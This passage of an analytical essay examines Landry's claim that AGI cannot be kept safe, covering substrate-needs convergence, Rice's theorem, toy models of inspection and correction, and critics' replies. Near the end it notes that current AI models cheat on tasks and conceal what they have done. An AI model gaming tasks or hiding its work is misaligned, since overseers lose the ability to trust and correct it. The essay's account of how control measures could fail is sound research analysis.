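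In its press release, the group put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%, on the grounds that nobody can prove AGI won't eventually want something fatal to people. Ellen called this a leap in reasoning and supplied the missing steps from Landry's argument, in which AGI causes extinction regardless of what it wants. The group had adopted the certainty of Landry's conclusion but left out the mechanism that is supposed to justify it. Ellen also disagreed with his colleagues' view that AGI might arrive within the year, and criticised their use of expert surveys.

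Readers disliked the result, and the post's score on LessWrong fell to minus 16. One reader respected the protest but warned that the 99% figure would force natural allies, such as PauseAI members, to disagree in public. Another said that people would see only that figure, look up what experts believe and dismiss the protest group. Ellen accepted most of the criticism of the press release but kept the figure.

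In the *Stop AI Proposal*, the group demands a federal agency whose members must believe the control problem is unsolvable. This would make a disputed conclusion a condition of employment and exclude the officials most likely to notice if it were wrong. The group also proposes an eventual limit of 10¹² operations for training a neural network. A modern graphics chip performs that many in about a second or less, so almost every neural network in use would exceed the limit. Landry is more moderate on this point. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that narrow AI has real benefits.

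Stop AI had promised to remain non-violent. In late 2025 it expelled a co-founder. One of its leaders said the co-founder had punched him in a disagreement about the organisation. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with the group, as reported in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

### Since the start of 2025

Ellen's posts in early 2025 were mostly about other ways to restrict AI. He wrote about OpenAI's losses, copyright suits and the chance of a crash in AI investment, though in January he also asked LessWrong readers what they meant by saying alignment was "solvable in principle". The last firmly dated post in his list, from 1 April 2025, is about the market crash.

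Ellen's undated comments from around that spring or later show that the collaboration continued. He linked to new replies in which Landry rephrased a reader's questions in his own terms before answering them. In one reply, Landry corrected Ellen's explanation, which covered only machines made of hard parts, by saying that softer materials could count as artificial too. Ellen was also editing a long essay on whether people could offer machines anything that would make humans worth keeping alive. Web searches turn up nothing on the subject by either man dated 2026.

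## The argument that AGI cannot be kept safe, and the objections to it

Landry argues that competition drives companies and states to turn narrow AI into AGI, which cannot then be kept safe. In his account, exogenous alignment, which means keeping AGI favourable to people through outside conditions such as trade, fails because the machines stop needing people. Endogenous control, which means keeping AGI safe through how engineers build, monitor and correct it, fails because nobody can fully simulate, check or correct such a system. Selection among the machinery's parts then makes the Earth unlivable, leading to extinction. Since nobody could stop this process once it was under way, Landry concludes that people must not build AGI at all.

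Landry's argument does not require the machines to be brilliant or hostile. On The Jim Rutt Show in March 2023, he said they could be a tenth as smart as people and that it made no difference whether they were conscious.

### Competition and the end of trade

Landry starts from the multipolar trap, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. A firm that doesn't use AI loses business to one that does, and Rutt added that the threat of war alone puts states in the same position. Landry called this step in the argument likely rather than certain because it concerns markets and human behaviour. He accepts that AGI could do anything possible, but denies that it would do any of it for people's sake.

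The next step, from his dialogue *No People as Pets*, rests on chemistry, according to a layman's summary, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. Carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500°C, and silica, the raw material of computer chips, between 500 and 3,000°C. Machines also do better without the oxygen and water that living things need. The two could therefore share a planet only if a barrier separated them. People could not maintain a strong enough barrier, so the machines would have to, and it would have to stay perfect forever. A single gap might let in self-copying machinery that nothing alive could eat or outcompete.

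People would need to offer the machines something in return. Landry recognises three basic markets, for physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and derives all others from them. Machines would be better at labour, AGI by definition matches human intelligence, and machines do not mate with people. With nothing to trade, people could not expect the machines to keep them, even as pets.

An economist would object that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 parts or 10 meals in an hour, and a person can make one part or one meal. The machine gives up ten parts to make a meal and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the person cooks and sells the meal for five parts. But gains from trade do not guarantee anyone a living. Working horses could still pull carts after engines became cheap, but their work was worth less than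 their feed. Landry could make the same argument about people, though he would need to estimate what human work will be worth and what it will cost to support a person.

The list of markets also omits rent. Someone who owns land or a mine can live on the rent without working, as long as others respect their ownership. Whether machines would respect that ownership depends on how people design them.

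A commenter named Linda raised the more general problem in the discussion below the summary. She wrote that the argument shows only that people would be of no use to AGI, which restates the familiar alignment problem. An AI could care about people it has no use for, as parents care for a baby without needing its labour, but only if someone builds it to care.

Landry replied that alignment itself depends on metabolism, meaning how an agent gets energy and materials from its surroundings. He claimed that agents with a common metabolism grow more aligned over time while agents with different ones drift apart, and called this "the general theory of alignment convergence". Biology offers many counterexamples. Lions and hyenas have very similar metabolisms and fight over the same carcasses, while animals breathe the oxygen that plants release. The summary itself contains another counterexample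 in its answer to a question about carbon chips, which is that humans outcompeted chimpanzees despite their close biological kinship. Landry also told Linda that no control method could offset the drift, so his reply ultimately depends on endogenous control failing.

### Rice's theorem

Rutt thought that Rice's theorem was the deep theme of Landry's writing on AI. The theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about what programs do, rather than how they are written. Rice proved that for any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

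The proof works by reduction to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose that a perfect safety checker exists, and that "unsafe" means opening a certain valve. Take any program *T* and any input *x*, and write a new program *Q* that first simulates *T* on *x*, with no access to the valve, and then opens the valve. *Q* reaches its second instruction only if *T* stops:

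*Q* opens the valve ⇔ *T* halts on *x*

The checker's verdict on *Q* would therefore reveal whether *T* halts. But Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program *D* that takes another program's text, finds out whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. *D* would then halt on its own text if and only if it did not halt on it. *The hard problem of hard alignment* contains a similar reduction for a language model that must never advocate violence, along with a warning that this is no reason to give up.

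Engineers need not give up, because they do not have to check every possible program. They can restrict themselves to programs they know how to check. For example, no general method can decide whether any given program halts, but anyone can run a program inside a wrapper that cuts it off after a million steps, and the wrapped program always halts. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) answered a similar computability argument in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. Popular summaries had presented that argument as showing that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. CSER pointed out that the theorem does not imply this, and that if it did, it would undermine formal verification, the established field in which engineers prove that particular systems meet a specification.

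*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* answers that AGI would write its own programs, and that nobody could restrict it to ones that can be checked. This follows from the summary's definition of AGI as a machine that can expand itself and has no limits on its decisions. Linda saw no strong reason why anyone would have to build an AI like that. If the definition excludes every limited system, the conclusion does not apply to limited systems, however capable they are.

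*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by the computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan, also relies on strict definitions to prove that safety, trust and AGI are incompatible. It defines a system as safe only if it never makes a false claim, so a single harmless mistake would make the system unsafe.

Landry also claims more than Rice's theorem supports. In the April 2023 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he said the theorem means that nobody can establish in the general case that a system will be even 10% aligned over ten minutes. But the theorem is about exact answers for all programs, and it sets no limit on how likely a particular program is to behave well.

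Rutt made this objection using the example of bridges. No engineer can promise that a bridge will survive every earthquake or a 500-mile-an-hour wind, but engineers can reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use. Landry answered that engineers have equations that predict how a bridge will behave, and nobody has anything comparable for AI. He may be right about the equations, but this is a claim about the present state of engineering, which can improve, so it doesn't prove that AGI can't be kept safe.

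Rutt then suggested sending a model a million test inputs and studying the results. If it passed them all, and real use resembled the tests, the failure rate would very probably be below about three in a million. Landry's answer, much better than his appeal to Rice's theorem, was that people publish what a model writes and later models train on it, so the system's outputs change its future inputs. Real use then stops resembling the tests, and the statistics no longer apply.

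### Five things a controller would need

Landry told Rutt that keeping AGI safe would require people to know its inputs, model its inner workings, predict its outputs, compare those outputs with a standard of safety, and constrain any that failed. He thinks that none of the five is possible to the degree that safety requires, and that failure at any one would defeat the whole effort. Besides Rice's theorem, he cites physical limits such as the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, which means that no one can measure a particle's position and momentum exactly at the same time.

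Nobody can do any of the five perfectly. But a thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather or any knowledge of who opened the window, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Uncertainty about single particles does not stop it either. The question is how much control is enough, and in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen asks whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. He argues that it doesn't, because AGI could track only a tiny part of its effects on the world and small errors can grow, but he doesn't estimate either quantity. A thermostat also has an easier task, since a cold room is easy to detect and reverse, while some of the harms that Landry fears may be hard to detect and hard to reverse.

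### From no guarantee to certain disaster

Even if Landry is right about control, it follows only that nobody can guarantee safety, just as a bridge that nobody has inspected has no guarantee but may still stand for a century. Ellen distinguishes this from the stronger conclusion that AGI's chance of causing human extinction approaches certainty over time.

Landry holds the stronger view. In March 2023 he suggested to Rutt that the risk over the coming millennia could not be less than 99.99%. Over a thousand years, that averages about 0.9% a year. A constant yearly risk makes disaster almost certain eventually, but this isn't necessarily true if the risk falls. If it were 1% in the first century and halved in each century after that, the total would never exceed 2%. Landry therefore has to show that something stops the risk from falling, and he proposes that substrate-needs convergence does.

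A substrate is the physical material and conditions that a system runs on. AGI would consist of many parts that wear out, so it would have to make replacements and run the mines, chemical plants and factories needed to make them. Parts whose side effects happen to help them get maintained and copied become more common, even if no program has this as a goal. Over many generations, the machinery comes to produce the conditions its parts need.

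Instrumental convergence, the better-known idea, depends on an AI having a goal. An AI told to make paperclips seeks money, computers and protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Removing the goal would remove this danger, but substrate-needs convergence requires only variation, copying and time. Rutt illustrated it with 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, of which only a few tend to expand, and by 2100 those few dominate. Landry agreed that this was the argument. He thinks instrumental convergence would accelerate the process and make things worse.

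Rutt proposed keeping people in the design process and the supply chain so that they could turn the machines off. Landry thought this would work for a time, but that competition would keep opening leaks. Each leak would make the machinery a little better at persisting, and the gains would add up. He also noted that chip factories already keep people out of their clean rooms because human bodies shed dust and moisture.

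### A toy case

An invented example makes the disagreement over correction easier to see. Suppose that one machine part in a million is a variant that multiplies 1% faster per generation than the original. After *n* generations, the ratio of variants to originals is

10⁻⁶ × 1.01ⁿ

The ratio reaches 1 after about 1,390 generations, or roughly 350 years if a generation takes three months. Ellen reports Landry's own estimate that machinery of this kind would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. The agreement doesn't support his estimate, because the numbers used here are invented and others would give different dates.

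If inspectors remove 1% of the variants in each generation, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, and the variant slowly dies out. The inspectors can miss 99 variants out of 100 and still eliminate the variant over time, as long as every variant runs the same risk of removal.

Landry and Ellen would dispute that condition. Ellen points out that small viruses escape the immune system more often, so selection keeps viruses small. If a tenth of the variants were undetectable to inspectors, that tenth would start at one in ten million and still equal the originals in number after about 1,620 generations, only about 230 generations later than without inspection. Ellen adds that correction burdens the machinery, so versions that drop it would spread.

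The factory could get round the blind spot by replacing a random 1% of all parts in each generation with exact copies of the original. The variants would then dwindle whether or not anyone could detect them. Ellen would object that perfect hardware copies are infeasible, and that machinery which keeps learning will outgrow its original design. In a comment on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, he also complained that researchers with a background in pure mathematics or physics often don't understand how error correction works in practice.

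The point about learning is stronger than the point about hardware. A worn chip does not pass its wear on to its replacement, so selection can build only on changes that get into the designs, the software or the factories. Computers can copy designs and software almost without error, but a system that rewrites them to cope with new conditions introduces changes on purpose. The dispute is therefore about whether correction can keep up with those changes, which neither side has measured.

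### Could the machines hold back?

In the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one reader accepted that the physical needs of machines would create a pressure but doubted that machines must give in to it. As examples of restraint, the reader noted that people can toilet-train a child and that Hindus in India have long declined to eat cows. The reader suggested that machines might be designed with similar inhibitions, perhaps robust enough to last over geological time, or that they could leave Earth and use the rest of the solar system.

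Ellen replied that a child depends on its parents and does only local damage, whereas self-sufficient machinery would depend on nobody and spread across the planet. As for the machines leaving, he compared them to an invasive species in Australia, which cannot decide as a population to move to another island. Some would stay and multiply. This is a good answer if the machines are many and uncoordinated, but not if they are a single system that can police its own parts. Ellen excludes such a system, again because he argues that control must fail.

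The reader concluded that Ellen had at best shown the problem to be unsolvable in practice, not in logic. Ellen answered that this would also justify restricting AI. He is right, but saying the problem is unsolvable in practice is a much weaker claim than Landry's.

Rutt also had doubts about the environmental damage. He guessed that all the world's chip factories would fit into 100 square miles and its data centres into perhaps 1,000, far less than farming takes up. In the April episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Landry said that pollution from factories and mines spreads beyond their sites. He also claimed, wrongly, that if energy use kept growing as it has for a thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's well within 400 years. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth would have to give off more than a billion times as much to match the temperature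 of the Sun's surface. Reaching that level in 400 years would take growth of more than 5% a year, several times the average rate of the past thousand years. Rutt replied that exponential growth always stops at some point, and that people could cap energy use at about 4,000 watts each.

Landry agreed that people's real influence lay in collective choice. He wants them to coordinate and never build AGI, and he would support this by separating business from government, as many countries separate church and state. But if competition eventually defeats every barrier around AGI, it should eventually defeat a ban too. Landry could answer that a ban is easier to enforce, since a chip factory draws on suppliers from six continents and is hard to hide. That is a sensible reason to prefer a ban, but he would then be accepting that an imperfect safeguard can be worth having.

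### Does it need the metaphysics?

Landry's argument mostly does not depend on his own philosophical system. It uses Rice's theorem and selection, which are standard in computer science and biology, and a reader can assess both without having heard of his modalities. Landry told Rutt that several independent routes lead to his impossibility result. One of them relies on symmetry and causation, which are terms from his system, but a reader who rejects that route can still consider the others.

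The metaphysics has more influence on the remedy. Landry says any solution must come from outside engineering, because engineering works by causation and only choice can prevent the process from starting. This fits his triple of change, causation and choice. His claim that exactly three markets underlie all trade resembles his claim that every domain has exactly three basic concepts, though he may have reached the claim about markets separately.

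### What present systems test

Landry said in March 2023 that GPT-4 was already a general intelligence in the sense that it could take in and connect several kinds of material, such as text and images. Ellen was more cautious and placed GPT-4 in a "fuzzy gap" between narrow and general AI. Ellen defined general AI as machinery that can operate, maintain and produce its own parts without people. The extinction argument applies only to AGI in Ellen's sense, because a model that can discuss a photograph but depends on people for its electricity and chips does not pose the kind of threat Landry describes.

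People still use the term in both ways. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one request to the next. These results are impressive evidence of breadth and learning, but they don't show whether Astra could run a mine.

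Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI development, has proposed a milestone much more like Ellen's. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in Asterisk, she described AI systems with their own factories, mines and robots that could keep growing in number if a plague killed everyone. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she judged this plausible within five to ten years. If she is right, Landry's starting conditions may arrive much sooner than his talk of centuries suggests.

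Current AI systems provide evidence about the early steps of Landry's argument. The race to build more general AI has gone much as he expected. Models that cheat on tasks or conceal what they have done are evidence that developers cannot yet reliably control what they train, though this supports ordinary worries about misalignment as much as his. A perfectly behaved model would not refute him, because he expects the harm to come from selection among parts, whatever any one model intends.

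Researchers could test that claim more directly by letting programs copy and modify themselves in a closed simulation, adding correction of varying strength, and measuring whether harmful variants still take over as the system grows more complex. Economists could also track how much human labour it takes to make a chip, from the mine to the finished product. If that figure fell towards zero, the machinery Landry describes would be close to existing.
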